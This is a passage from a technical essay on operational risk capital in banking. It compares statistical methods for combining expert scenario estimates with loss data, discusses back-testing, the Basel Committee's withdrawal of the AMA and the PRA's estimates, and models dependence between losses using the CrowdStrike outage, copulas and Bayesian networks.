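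The size of the simulated sample depends on the scenarios and not on the bank's loss record, so three years of data count for as much as thirty. The method also never lowers a probability. Babbel (2010) defends this in *A Note on Scenario Analysis in the Measurement of Operational Risk Capital*, arguing that scenarios should supplement the loss history and not soften it. But if experts overestimate as often as they underestimate, the rule uses their overestimates and ignores their underestimates.

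Dutta and Babbel themselves advise against the method for risks with too few internal losses to give a stable curve. They also warn that the result may become unstable if the number of scenarios exceeds 5% to 10% of the annual number of losses. Most of their evidence that the method works comes from tests that the consultancy they both worked for ran at client banks.

### Reweighting the curve exactly

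The modeller can skip the refit and change the probabilities directly. Let $f$ be the historical severity density, $P$ the probability it gives to the scenario's range $A$, and $p$ the probability the experts give. The new density is

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p}{P}\,f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is in } A \\[2mm] \dfrac{1-p}{1-P}\,f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the example, every loss size above EUR 15 million becomes 4.3 times as likely and every smaller one about 0.2% less likely. The 1-in-1,000-year loss doubles to about EUR 105 million.

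The statistician Hennie Venter devised a version for several 1-in-$c$-year losses, which De Jongh, de Wet and colleagues published in *Combining scenario and historical data in the loss distribution approach*. The experts' answers divide the loss sizes into bands, and each band gets its own multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means the experts and the data agree. De Jongh, Raubenheimer and Gericke, in *Construction of Forward-Looking Distributions Using Limited Historical Data and Scenario Assessments*, recommend showing the experts any multiplier far from 1 and letting them reconsider. This catches misunderstandings, but if the experts simply move their answers towards the data, the model counts the data twice.

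Above the largest loss the experts estimate, the reweighted curve keeps the shape of the historical one. For example, if they say "EUR 15 to 25 million, once in 20 years", reweighting leaves the 1-in-1,000-year loss at about EUR 53 million, because their range doesn't cover losses above EUR 25 million. Babbel prefers such closed ranges because people give inconsistent answers about open-ended ones. A bank that uses closed ranges needs at least one scenario in the region that determines its capital.

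Statisticians call the general technique entropic tilting. It finds the distribution closest to the starting distribution among all those that agree with a scenario. The formula above is the solution when the scenario states a single probability. Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2025) apply the technique to economic forecasts in *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk*. They build a distribution for each scenario of the US Federal Reserve's staff, then look for the weighted mixture that best matches a separate statistical forecast. If even the best mixture matches poorly, the list of scenarios is incomplete. The staff's lists from December 2007 and December 2018 both lacked a very negative scenario for growth. A bank could test its scenario list in the same way.

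*Stressing Dynamic Loss Models* (Kroell, Pesenti and Jaimungal, 2022) places the condition on the total loss over a period instead of on single losses. The closest model that meets it has a different frequency and severity, both of which vary with time and with the losses so far. But the method requires a figure for the total loss, which is usually what the bank wants to find out.

### Ergashev's worst cases

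According to Shevchenko and Peters, Bakhodir Ergashev starts from the view that only worst-case scenarios contain valuable information about the tail. Adding moderate scenarios to a sample can even do harm by lowering the estimated quantile. In a sample of 10,000 losses, the 99.9% quantile is roughly the tenth largest loss. After a modeller adds 1,000 moderate scenario losses, it is roughly the eleventh largest, which is smaller.

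Experts estimate the worst loss they expect over each of several periods, such as 5, 20 and 100 years. The modeller compares each estimate with the quantile for that period in the severity distribution fitted to historical losses. If the quantile is smaller, the modeller refits the distribution, requiring that quantile to be at least as large as the estimate. The result is an ordinary severity distribution with a heavier tail.

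In the fraud example, the historical curve gives a 20-year loss of EUR 6.3 million, while the experts estimated EUR 15 million. The best-fitting lognormal curve that meets the condition has a median of EUR 23,400 and $\sigma = 2.25$, and its 1-in-1,000-year loss is EUR 164 million.

The condition applies regardless of how much data there is, so the result would be the same if the historical curve were based on 25,000 losses instead of 250. One exaggerated figure can therefore set the capital, while an understated one has no effect. A hard minimum seems better suited to a stress test than to a best estimate. *Integrating Stress Scenarios into Risk Quantification Models* (Ergashev, Abdymomunov and Blei, 2014) extends the approach to market and credit risk and to stress tests of risk models.

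### Cope's model and the Dirichlet process

Cope, who splits a category of losses into its separate mechanisms, combines expert opinion with data in a way that does not assume a lognormal or any other family of curves. The tool for this is the Dirichlet process, a prior over whole distributions. It has two inputs, the experts' severity distribution $H$ and a number $\alpha$. After $n$ recorded losses, the estimated probability that a loss is at most $x$ is

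$$\tilde H(x) = \frac{\alpha H(x) + k(x)}{\alpha + n}$$

where $k(x)$ is the number of recorded losses no larger than $x$. In effect, the experts' opinion counts as $\alpha$ losses that the bank has already seen, spread out as the experts described.

Shevchenko and Peters give an example with $\alpha = 10$. An expert states a maximum loss of USD 600 million and the chance of exceeding each of several amounts. The bank then records eight losses, of USD 20, 30, 50, 80, 120, 170, 220 and 280 million. The table also shows the results for $\alpha = 1$.

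| Chance that a loss exceeds | Expert | Eight losses | Combined, $\alpha = 10$ | Combined, $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USD 50 million | 25% | 62.5% | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| USD 120 million | 10% | 37.5% | 22.2% | 34.4% |
| USD 280 million | 6.7% | 0% | 3.7% | 0.7% |

For USD 120 million, the expert contributes $10 \times 0.1 = 1$ imaginary loss and the record contributes 3, which makes 4 out of 18. To choose $\alpha$, the modeller can tell the experts what a given value implies about their estimates. With $\alpha = 10$, a stated chance of 10% means an 80% probability that the true chance lies between about 1% and 23%. Cope expects suitable values to be low for rare scenarios, often below 10 and possibly as low as 1.

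As the last row of the table shows, the formula has a weakness above the largest recorded loss, where it multiplies the expert's probability by $\alpha/(\alpha+n)$ even if the recorded losses are irrelevant to the tail. Suppose that the bank with 50 software faults a year and a data-centre loss once in 50 years models all system failures together. After ten years with 500 software faults and no data-centre loss, a prior with $\alpha = 10$ gives an estimated frequency of one data-centre loss in 2,550 years. If the bank models the two mechanisms separately, the 500 faults do not affect the data-centre estimate. The severity of a data-centre loss stays as the experts described it, and its frequency falls only to once in 60 years, as in the earlier Poisson-gamma example. A bank that uses the Dirichlet process should therefore separate the mechanisms first.

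The experts also have to describe the whole distribution up to its maximum. In the example, losses above USD 600 million have zero probability, however the data are combined, until one happens.

### Dempster-Shafer combination

Dempster-Shafer theory lets a source assign probability to a range without specifying how that probability is spread within it. Each source supplies a list of ranges with probabilities that add up to one. The lower bound on the chance of exceeding an amount is the total probability of the ranges that lie entirely above it. The upper bound also includes the ranges that lie partly above it.

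In an example from Shevchenko and Peters, one source gives a probability of one third each to the ranges 5–20, 10–25 and 15–30, and another does the same for 10–25, 15–30 and 22–35. The chance of exceeding 20 is between 0 and 67% for the first source and between 33% and 100% for the second. Dempster's rule intersects every range from one source with every range from the other and multiplies their probabilities. It discards the one pair that doesn't overlap, 5–20 and 22–35 (probability 1/9), and scales up the probabilities of the other eight to sum to 1. The combined chance of exceeding 20 is between 25% and 75%.

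Dempster's rule discards conflict between sources, which can give absurd results. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that an outage would cost less than EUR 1 million and gives a 1% chance to a cost of EUR 1 to 10 million. Another is 99% sure that it would cost more than EUR 10 million and also gives 1% to the middle range. The rule makes the middle range certain because it is the only one both experts consider possible, although both thought it very unlikely. Other versions of the rule try to fix this. The rule also assumes that the sources are independent, which experts from one workshop seldom are.

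Loss data are hard to fit into this framework. The usual 95% confidence band around a record of ten losses extends about 41 percentage points either side, and narrowing it to 0.1 points would take about 1.8 million losses. Shevchenko and Peters find it unclear how to combine such a statistical band with an expert's fixed limits. They also report the view that Bayesian methods can handle the same problems by testing several priors. A simpler alternative is the envelope, which keeps the lowest and highest bounds that any expert gives. This works if at least one expert is right, but a single very vague expert can make the bounds too wide to be useful.

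### How far the answers differ

Suppose the fraud experts give three answers instead of one: EUR 6 million for the 7-year loss, 15 million for the 20-year loss and 50 million for the 100-year loss. The historical curve gives 3.1, 6.3 and 16 million. The table shows the resulting 1-in-1,000-year loss in millions of euros, calculated with the single-loss approximation. The last row uses another method, which fits a generalised Pareto distribution through the experts' answers and uses it alone for losses above the 7-year level.

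| Method | 20-year answer only | All three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Historical curve alone | 53 | 53 |
| Adding losses and refitting (Dutta and Babbel) | 59 | 65 |
| Exact reweighting (Venter) | 105 | 143 |
| Worst cases as minimums (Ergashev) | 164 | 193 |
| Tail from the experts only | – | 249 |

Given the same losses and the same expert answers, the methods produce capital figures that differ by a factor of almost four. Their ranking depends on the example, in which the experts expected worse losses than the data imply. If the experts had been more optimistic than the data imply, Dutta and Babbel's method and Ergashev's would have left the historical figure unchanged or nearly so, and the other two would have lowered it.

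Which figure is closest to the truth depends on how accurate the experts are. De Jongh, Raubenheimer and Gericke used a simulation to compare Venter's method with the expert-only tail. They generated seven years of losses from Burr distributions with six different tails, changed the true 7-, 20- and 100-year losses by random errors of up to 40%, and compared the resulting capital figures with the true one. They repeated this 1,000 times for each setting.

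With ten or fewer losses a year, the expert-only tail was usually more accurate. Venter's method did better at that frequency only when the tails were short and the experts' errors were large. With 50 or more losses a year and expert errors that could reach 20% or more, Venter's method was more accurate, and its advantage grew with the number of losses and the size of the errors.

The simulation's conditions favored both methods. The experts were right on average, and errors of 40% are small compared with the tenfold disagreements possible for rare events. The simulation also fitted a Burr curve to losses from a Burr distribution, whereas a real bank doesn't know which family is right. Knowing the family helps Venter's method in particular, because it relies on the historical curve beyond the experts' largest answer.

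### Which method to use

For a risk with 50 or more losses a year, Venter's reweighting looks like the best default. It reproduces the experts' frequencies exactly, keeps what the data show about the rest of the curve, and produces multipliers that show where the experts and the data disagree. The committee can accept a large multiplier if the experts are confident and can give reasons. If they are vague, a multiplier of 4 is a reason to go back to the workshop before changing the capital.

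With ten or fewer losses a year, the historical curve is too uncertain to extrapolate, and confident experts should determine the tail. The expert-only method works only if the gap between their 7-year and 100-year losses is more than 2.53 times the gap between their 7-year and 20-year losses. Answers of EUR 10, 20 and 35 million for the 7-, 20- and 100-year losses fail this test, because the gaps are EUR 25 million and EUR 10 million, a ratio of 2.5. No generalised Pareto distribution with a tail at least as heavy as an exponential tail passes through these answers, so the facilitator should ask the experts to reconsider them.

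Estimation is hardest when there are few losses and the experts are vague. A Bayesian prior with a wide range, or a Dirichlet process with a low $\alpha$ for each mechanism, at least lets new losses change the estimate quickly. Until a loss happens, though, the estimated severity distribution is the experts' own, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Their uncertainty appears only in the range around that estimate, so the bank has to report the range along with the capital figure. If the experts can give only ranges, the envelope is safer than Dempster's rule because it keeps their disagreement visible.

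## Checking scenario estimates against later losses

The methods above can turn the same answers into capital figures that differ by a factor of almost four. For a 1-in-1,000-year loss, comparing these figures with later losses is of little help in finding out which is right.

Suppose a bank estimates its 1-in-1,000-year loss and then goes ten years without exceeding it. If the estimate is right, the chance of ten such years is $0.999^{10}$, or 99%. If losses of that size happen once in 100 years, the chance is $0.99^{10}$, or 90%. Ten years without a larger loss are therefore almost as probable when the estimated frequency is ten times too low. The bank would need 299 such years to rule out the 1-in-100 rate at the usual 5% level.

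A loss above the estimate is much stronger evidence. The chance of at least one such loss in ten years is 1% if the estimate is right and 9.6% if the true rate is 1 in 100, so a loss favours the higher rate by almost ten to one. But a bank with the higher rate still has a 90% chance of seeing no such loss in that time, and if one occurs, the bank learns of its mistake from the loss that the capital was meant to cover.

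### Testing the moderate estimates

Banks can test less extreme estimates. *Back-testing* means comparing a model's past predictions with what happened. *Modeling dependency between operational risk losses and macroeconomic variables* does this at the 90% level. The model predicts an amount that losses should exceed in one period out of ten, and the analyst counts the periods in which they did, which the paper calls exceptions:

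$$\text{exception rate} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I_t$$

Here $T$ is the number of periods, and $I_t$ is 1 if the loss in period $t$ reached the predicted amount and 0 otherwise. A rate well above 10% suggests that the model understates the risk.

Even at this level, annual data provide a weak test. A bank with ten years of losses would need four exceptions to reject the model at the 5% level. If the true rate were one year in five, twice what the model predicts, four or more would occur only 12% of the time. Quarterly data provide a stronger test. Eight or more exceptions in 40 quarters have a 4% chance if the model is right and a 56% chance if the true rate is one quarter in five. However, the quarterly test concerns a loss that the bank expects to exceed once every two and a half years.

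Scenario estimates are better tested by pooling many of them. Suppose the experts have stated a 1-in-20-year loss for each of 40 scenarios. One scenario would produce an average of 0.25 exceedances in five years, which is too few to test, but all 40 should produce about 10. If the losses are independent and the estimates are right, 18 or more exceedances would occur about 1.4% of the time, and three or fewer about 1% of the time. The test can therefore reveal experts who are too optimistic or too pessimistic. If such losses actually happen once in ten years, there is a 70% chance of 18 or more exceedances. If they happen once in 13 years, the chance is only 28%, so the test detects large errors but often misses moderate ones.

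The 1.4% chance of 18 or more exceedances applies only if they are independent. Suppose instead that they come in threes because one failed system upgrade or one court ruling triggers several scenarios at once. The expected number is still 10, but the chance of 18 or more rises to 12% even though every estimate is right. The bank should therefore group losses that had a common cause before counting them.

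The bank also has to keep the estimates as the experts first gave them. If it revises a figure after a loss and tests the new figure, the estimate will pass because it already reflects that loss. A bank that updates its scenarios every January can test each year's losses against that January's figures, which still gives 200 scenario-years in five years. Some losses come to light late, as the payment protection cases did, so a test that looked reassuring in 2009 would have looked very different in 2012. Old tests are therefore worth repeating with the losses that have emerged since.

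A good result at the 1-in-20 level gives only weak support for the 1-in-1,000-year figure. The three curves fitted to the PRA's example give the same 1-in-10-year and 1-in-50-year losses, but their 1-in-1,000-year losses differ by a factor of three, so no number of moderate losses can show which curve is right. Moderate events can, however, test the assumptions behind a severe scenario. The moderate version of the data-centre scenario assumed that 40,000 customers would claim compensation. If 100,000 claim after a real 12-hour outage, the severe version's assumption of a million claimants also needs to be reviewed.

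Testing the extreme estimates directly would require pooling data from many banks. If 100 banks each estimate their own 1-in-1,000-year loss, about one loss should exceed its estimate in ten years. The chance of four or more is 2% if the estimates are right and 99% if the true rate is 1 in 100 per year. This again assumes that losses are independent, which industry-wide fines would violate. Someone would also need to hold every bank's original estimates and later losses, and in practice that means a supervisor.

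### What the 2008 data collection found

The best public evidence on how scenarios compare with recorded losses is in the Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009). Sixty-five banks submitted 9,687 scenarios. The median number per bank was 115 overall, 71 in North America and 673 in Japan, so banks in different regions were clearly using the term "scenario analysis" for different practices.

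At the median bank, scenarios made up 93.8% of all scenarios and recorded losses above EUR 10 million, or about 15 scenarios for every loss. This ratio doesn't measure accuracy, because a scenario expected once in 200 years counts as much as a loss that happened last year. Weighted by frequency, the scenarios' share was 70.9%, so the experts expected such losses about 2.4 times as often as they appeared in the records. In Australia and North America, the expected and recorded frequencies were roughly equal.

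Short loss records can miss rare, large losses, so a ratio of 2.4 does not mean that the experts were too pessimistic. The Committee had asked for at least three years of losses, and a bank that suffers a EUR 10 million loss once in ten years on average has a 74% chance of seeing none in three years. The comparison is more informative for smaller losses because the records contain more of them. The table shows medians across banks, with frequencies per year for each EUR 1 billion of gross income.

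| Measure | Scenarios | Recorded losses |
|---|---|---|
| Losses above EUR 1 million, AMA banks | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Losses above EUR 1 million, other banks | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Losses above EUR 10 million, all banks | 0.05 | 0 |
| Among losses above EUR 1 million, the amount that 5% exceed | EUR 19.0 million | EUR 14.1 million |

At the AMA banks, the scenarios implied slightly fewer losses above EUR 1 million than the records contained, while at the other banks they implied more than three times as many. The Basel Committee suggests that AMA banks had better-developed processes for both scenario and loss data, but warns that results vary so widely between banks that such differences may not be significant. The agreement at AMA banks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their experts were supposed to consult the loss data before giving estimates, which may explain part of the match.

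The figures for the far tail are more troubling. The banks' scenarios implied a median 1-in-100-year loss of EUR 88.4 million and a median 1-in-1,000-year loss of EUR 194.4 million, only 2.2 times as large. In the PRA's example, the same ratio is 2.9 on the Weibull curve, which has the thinnest tail of the three, 3.9 on the lognormal and 7.3 on the Pareto. A ratio between two medians is a rough measure, because the two figures may come from different banks. But there is reason to expect a thin tail, because 34 of the 65 banks gave a single amount and a single frequency for each scenario, and the Committee fitted no curve for them. Their 1-in-1,000-year loss could not exceed their largest scenario, even if the experts could have described a worse version of it.

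Some scenarios were instead too high. The largest put the loss at EUR 101.2 billion, although the 10.6 million losses that 119 banks had recorded added up to EUR 59.6 billion. The median bank's largest scenario was about EUR 65 million. A challenger should have asked to see the calculation behind the EUR 101.2 billion, even though nobody can prove that such a loss is impossible.

The 20 largest recorded losses averaged EUR 880 million, more than four times the median bank's 1-in-1,000-year figure. Most of them probably fell on banks much larger than the median, whose own estimates would have been higher. Checking whether any bank's losses exceeded its own estimate would require comparing each bank's scenarios with its later losses, and the Committee did not publish these figures. Most of the records ended in December 2007 or March 2008, before the worst of the financial crisis and the fines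 that followed.

Later public evidence is more limited. Dutta and Babbel called the use of scenarios in capital measurement "arbitrary and often inaccurate", but they were proposing a replacement and compared scenarios with past losses, not later ones. In *A pilot project for peer benchmarking of operational risk scenarios*, eight US banks designed and quantified scenarios with a common method, then compared the results and drivers. This can reveal that one bank assumes half as many affected customers as its peers for no good reason, but not an error that all eight share. Studies that fix a set of estimates and then count later losses, as the pooled test would, are hard to find.

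### The PRA's three estimates

Without a direct test, a supervisor can compare several imperfect estimates of the same quantity. For the largest British firms, the PRA (2026) makes three estimates of the 1-in-1,000-year loss from operational risks other than misconduct. It set out the method in May 2026 and left the three estimates unchanged in its July update (PRA, 2026).

| Estimate | Starting point | Step to the 1-in-1,000-year loss |
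|---|---|---|
| C1 | The firm's forecast of its expected operational losses | An assumed relationship between expected and unexpected loss |
| C2 | The average of the five largest losses in each year, by type of event | A Pareto distribution whose shape the PRA has fixed for each type; the type with the largest result counts |
| C3 | The firm's scenarios | A fat-tailed distribution for each scenario; the five largest results added together, less a fixed allowance for diversification |

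Each has a different weakness. C1 does not separate frequent small losses from rare large ones. In an earlier example, software faults and data-centre failures each cost a bank an average of EUR 1 million a year, so C1 would give both the same capital. If the cost of each event follows an exponential distribution, the 1-in-1,000-year loss is about EUR 1.7 million for software faults and EUR 150 million for data-centre failures.

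C2 uses actual losses, but the result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. On a Pareto curve, the 1-in-1,000-year loss is 32 times the 1-in-1-year loss if the exponent is 2, 100 times if it is 1.5 and 316 times if it is 1.2. C2 also looks back only five years. Of the three, only C3 can include an event the firm has never suffered, but it has all the faults of expert judgement.

PRA supervisors consider the range of the three estimates rather than their average. They also consider how confident they are in the firm's scenario process and loss data, how well the firm manages risk, and its peers' figures. A wide gap between the estimates is a reason to look for a cause, and the likely cause depends on which estimate stands out.

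Suppose C1 and C2 are both about GBP 200 million and C3 is GBP 600 million. The experts may have identified a real danger that has not yet caused a loss, or they may have exaggerated the risk. The reviewer should find out which of the five scenarios accounts for the difference and whether the experts can explain that scenario's cost item by item. If one scenario contributes GBP 400 million and its 1-in-50-year loss is only GBP 50 million, the gap comes mainly from the curve.

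If C2 is GBP 600 million and C3 is 200 million, the firm has more to explain, because extrapolating its recent losses gives a far larger risk than its experts describe. The scenarios may omit the type of event that caused those losses, or the experts may believe that the firm has since fixed the weakness. The second explanation can be valid. In its response to the consultation, the Prudential Regulation Authority accepted that a mechanical link between past losses and capital would be wrong, and left its supervisors to judge whether old losses are still relevant. But because banks often say they have learned from a large loss, the firm should have to show what it changed.

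A high C1 alone usually means that the business has many small, predictable losses, such as card fraud, and that the assumed relationship is too severe for it. A low C1 with a high C2 may mean that the firm's forecast leaves out bad years.

Close agreement is only partly reassuring, because the forecast, the five largest losses and the experts' evidence pack all draw on the same few years of history, and a quiet period lowers all three. All three estimates also use the PRA's assumptions about tails, so if real tails are heavier than the PRA assumes, the estimates could agree and all be too low.

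### Why Basel withdrew the AMA

The AMA allowed each bank to answer these questions in its own way, and the Basel Committee eventually decided that this freedom was the problem. In *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (March 2016), the Committee reported that it had reviewed banks' models. It blamed the AMA's "inherent complexity" and the many ways banks modelled the risk, which made their results hard to compare. It said these problems had made risk-weighted assets, the figures against which supervisors measure capital, more variable and had "eroded confidence" in capital ratios. The Committee proposed a single formula for all banks, based on financial statements and past losses.

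The complaint was about a lack of comparability, which one can establish without waiting for losses. Earlier sections gave strong evidence of it. The share of capital that came from scenarios differed widely between regions, and reasonable methods applied to identical inputs give very different results.

The 2008 data give another reason for suspicion. Operational risk capital was 10.8% of gross income at the median AMA bank and 12.8% at the median non-AMA bank, although AMA banks recorded losses above EUR 1 million two to three times as often for their size. The Basel Committee noted that AMA banks were generally larger and recorded their losses more completely, which explains some of the difference in losses but not why their capital was lower. Banks that expected a model to reduce their capital requirement also had the most reason to apply to use one.

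Defenders of internal models answered that the formula would be worse. Peters, Shevchenko and Hassani (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, found the formula unstable, insensitive to risk and super-additive, meaning that a group can need more capital than its parts would need separately. They wanted to keep the AMA and standardise the way banks model within it. *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (2016), by risk managers at Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse, reversed the Committee's argument. In their tests, capital under the formula generally varied more between banks than capital from fitting the loss data. They also objected that a bank would gain nothing from better management, because the formula did not take it into account.

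Two industry associations, the IIF and GFMA (2016), added figures. In a study by ORX, the loss-data consortium, 75% of the banks surveyed would have needed more capital under the formula, and the median increase was 33%. The associations also pointed out that the proposal counted a loss of EUR 101 million 19 times and a loss of EUR 99 million only 14 times, and that a ten-year-old loss would suddenly drop out of the calculation. They asked the Committee to include scenario analysis, so that the formula would look forward as well as back. (The final standard dropped the size thresholds, but did not add scenarios.)

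Most of these critics built internal models or represented banks that would have to hold more capital, but several of their objections rest on arithmetic that anyone can check. These objections show that the formula measures risk poorly, but to show that the AMA measured it well, its defenders would have needed the kind of forward test described above. The Committee chose a number that outsiders can reproduce over one that might be more accurate but that nobody could verify, which seems the right choice for a legal minimum.

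### Where scenarios still count in 2026

According to ORX's *Prudential Regulation Authority confirms final Basel 3.1 rules* (2026), the formula that replaces the AMA applies in the United Kingdom from 1 January 2027, and the multiplier that would have reflected each bank's losses is fixed at 1. Two British banks with the same financial statements will therefore have the same minimum requirement for operational risk, even if one has lost ten times as much as the other. ORX estimates from 2025 data that the formula raises requirements by around 26% for British banks, 27% for European firms and 19% across all the jurisdictions it studied. ORX lists Australia, Brazil, Canada, the European Union, Japan, South Africa and Switzerland as jurisdictions that have already implemented the Basel framework.

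Scenario analysis is still used in Pillar 2, the second layer of the rules, in which the supervisor adds capital for risks that the common formula misses. The PRA's expectations for scenarios, described earlier, belong to this layer. Smaller firms may add up their scenarios in a simplified way. For the largest firms, the PRA considers it good practice to compare scenario figures with actual losses over time and reassess them. The Basel Committee's guidelines still include scenarios among their risk-management tools. Large US banks also use them in stress tests, for which the Federal Reserve runs its own model of operational losses.

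A formula that ignores scenarios now sets the minimum capital requirement, and scenarios help supervisors judge how much to add. A mistake in a scenario therefore does less damage than it could under the AMA, but it also gets less outside attention.

### Signs that an exercise has failed

Reviewers cannot test the tail figures directly, so they have to look for faults in how the bank produced them, such as estimates that never change. An estimate can reasonably stay almost the same after a year without the event. If experts expect an event once in 50 years, with the coefficient of variation of 1 suggested earlier, such a year should move their estimate only to once in 51 years, a change too small to record. If the event happens, the estimate should move to about once in 25 years. A frequency that stays at once in 50 years after the event, or after the bank has replaced the system concerned,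 suggests that somebody copied last year's form.

A large loss that no scenario covered is a more serious sign. The bank can check every loss above, say, EUR 1 million against the scenario list in force when the loss happened. If three of 12 losses have no match, about a quarter of the bank's large losses may come from causes its experts did not consider. With so few losses, the true share could be from 5% to 57%, but even 5% would be reason to search for missing scenarios.

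The bank should also record losses that a scenario described but understated, because they need a different remedy. Société Générale monitored rogue trading as a risk category but underestimated how large a hidden position could become, and a longer list of scenarios would not have corrected that.

The third sign is a total that keeps matching a capital target, such as last year's figure or the amount the finance department budgeted. Scenario results are very sensitive to their inputs, so if the experts revise a dozen scenarios and the total stays within 2% of the target year after year, somebody is probably adjusting the estimates to fit.

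The record of changes can show whether people revised the scenario estimates to lower the capital figure. The reviewer lists the revisions made after people first saw the figure and counts how many lowered it. If honest corrections are as likely to raise the figure as to lower it, the probability that nine or more out of ten lower it is about 1%. This test requires no loss data, and a reviewer can run it in an afternoon if the bank has kept both the first and final estimates.

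## Estimating the chance and size of simultaneous losses

Capital has to cover a bank's total losses for a year, so the bank needs to know how often several severe losses happen in the same year. Suppose the invented bank's experts give a payments outage and a large card fraud each a 5% chance of happening next year. If the two are independent, the chance of both happening is $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%$, or once in 400 years.

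Now suppose that the payment system and the fraud monitoring run the same security software. Each year there is a 2% chance that the supplier sends out a faulty update, and such an update triggers each loss with probability one half. To keep the total for each loss at 5%, its chance $r$ in a year without a faulty update has to satisfy

$$0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.98\,r = 0.05$$

which gives $r = 4.08\%$. The chance of both losses in one year is then

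$$0.02 \times 0.5^2 + 0.98\,r^2 = 0.66\%$$

or once in 151 years, 2.7 times as often as under independence. The experts' two estimates are the same as before. (If their 5% figures left out the faulty update, adding it would also raise each figure to about 6%, so the facilitator has to ask.)

The effect grows with the number of scenarios. Suppose the bank has ten, each with a 5% chance of costing EUR 100 million, and the update can trigger any of them in the same way.

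| | Independent | With the shared update |
|---|---|---|
| Two particular losses in one year | 1 in 400 years | 1 in 151 years |
| Five or more of the ten in one year | 1 in 15,700 years | 1 in 80 years |
| 1-in-1,000-year total | EUR 400 million | EUR 800 million |

Adding the ten separate 1-in-1,000-year losses gives EUR 1 billion, which assumes that all ten always happen together. Assuming independence gives half the correct figure, even though the correlation between any two of the losses is only 9%, where 0% means they are unrelated and 100% means they always happen together.

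### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the US security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its software. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the affected machines had to be repaired by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Parametrix, a company that models and insures cloud outages, estimated the direct loss to the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, at USD 5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft. Health care accounted for about USD 1.9 billion of this and banking for about USD 1.15 billion.

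A hospital and a bank have few operational risks in common, and their earlier loss records would have given little reason to expect both to suffer losses on the same day. They were connected because both had bought the same product. The invented bank has the same weakness, because its second data centre protects it against a heatwave but not against a faulty update that both sites install within the same hour. An inventory of software and suppliers can reveal such a dependency before it causes any loss.

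The losses differed widely in size even though their causes were similar. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and told investors that the outage had cost it USD 380 million in revenue and USD 170 million in expenses. Other large US airlines recovered sooner, but Delta's system for assigning crews to flights could not catch up with the cancellations.

Two losses that share a cause may also cost more or less together than separately. Engineers restoring payments cannot restart the fraud monitoring at the same time, so both failures last longer, but the bank may compensate a customer only once for both. Workshop participants should therefore treat the joint event as a scenario with its own cost table and subtract its frequency from that of each original scenario.

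### Four ways to represent dependence

The faulty update is a common cause stated in the scenario. Stating causes this way needs few numbers, and experts can explain each of them, but it includes only the causes somebody has thought of. *Operational risk dependencies* (Kelliher, Acharyya and colleagues, 2020) provides a starting list of causes that affect many operational risks, such as poor recruitment, weak governance and badly managed system projects. For example, a poorly tested new system can produce processing errors, wrong customer documents, outages and openings for hackers.

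A second method is to assume that the yearly numbers of different types of events rise and fall together, for example because staff turnover affects both processing errors and internal fraud. Part of the link in the data comes from record-keeping, because banks file some simultaneous losses under different categories. The model in Brechmann, Czado and Paterlini's *Modeling dependence of operational loss frequencies* is meant to capture these losses.

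Linking the numbers of events alone has little effect when losses are heavy-tailed. Suppose two risks always have exactly the same number of events in a year, that this number follows a Poisson distribution, and that the sizes are independent draws from the same lognormal distribution. The correlation between the two annual losses is

$$\frac{\mathrm{E}[X]^2}{\mathrm{E}[X^2]} = e^{-\sigma^2}$$

which is 1.8% for $\sigma = 2$. A faulty update can make both losses happen and also make both large, and this model leaves out the second effect. Peters, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2009), in *Dynamic operational risk*, instead let the frequency and severity parameters of all risks vary from year to year and link the parameters, so that a change in the law can raise several at once. They left the application to real data for later work.

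The third method, the copula, describes how the percentiles of several losses go together. Formally, a copula $C(u_1,\dots,u_d)$ is a joint distribution of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, each of which is uniform when taken alone. If $F_1,\dots,F_d$ are the separate distributions of the annual losses, the joint distribution is

$$F(y_1,\dots,y_d) = C\big(F_1(y_1),\dots,F_d(y_d)\big)$$

The simulation draws a set of linked percentiles, one for each scenario, such as 0.97 and 0.91, and converts each to a loss using that scenario's own distribution. The bank can therefore choose the dependence between scenarios without changing their individual distributions.

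The Gaussian copula, the most common choice, takes its dependence from the multivariate normal distribution and needs only a table of correlations. Far enough into the tail, it treats losses as almost independent, whereas the t and Gumbel copulas keep them dependent. The European Banking Authority ruled out the Gaussian copula for operational risk models before the AMA ended. Kelliher and colleagues think the objection to it can be overstated, since a Gaussian copula with high correlations may produce more simultaneous extreme losses than another copula with low correlations, and the correlations are largely guesswork anyway.

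Twenty risk categories need 190 correlations, which is far too many to ask a workshop to estimate. The estimates may also contradict each other. If fraud and outages have a correlation of 90%, and so do outages and processing errors, then fraud and processing errors must also be correlated. Kelliher and colleagues suggest sorting the 20 categories into four groups of five, which reduces the number of correlations to 46. For the pairs that matter most, a conditional question is easier to answer: if fraud has its worst year in 20, how likely is it that outages also have their worst year in 20?

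A Bayesian network extends the common-cause method to many causes. It is a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects, and a table gives the probability of each event for every combination of its causes. The faulty update and its two losses form a very small network. The arrows matter because a pandemic can keep a bank's staff out of the office, but a flooded office does not cause a pandemic. Kelliher and colleagues point out that a standard copula would link pandemics and office closures in both directions. A network can require many judgements, since a loss with five possible causes, each present or absent, needs 32 conditional probabilities.

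| Method | What experts can judge | What data can support |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause in the scenario | Which services share a supplier, system or team, and the chance of each loss once the cause occurs | How often the cause occurs, from near misses and incidents at other firms |
| Linked frequencies | Which working conditions affect several risks | Links between frequent, small losses |
| Copula | The chance of one bad year given another, for a few pairs | Links between moderate losses, but hardly the choice of copula |
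| Bayesian network | Each step from cause to loss | The probabilities of common steps, such as staff leaving |

For most banks, it makes sense to write out the few causes that could trigger many scenarios and use a copula with modest correlations for the remaining dependence.

### Measured correlations

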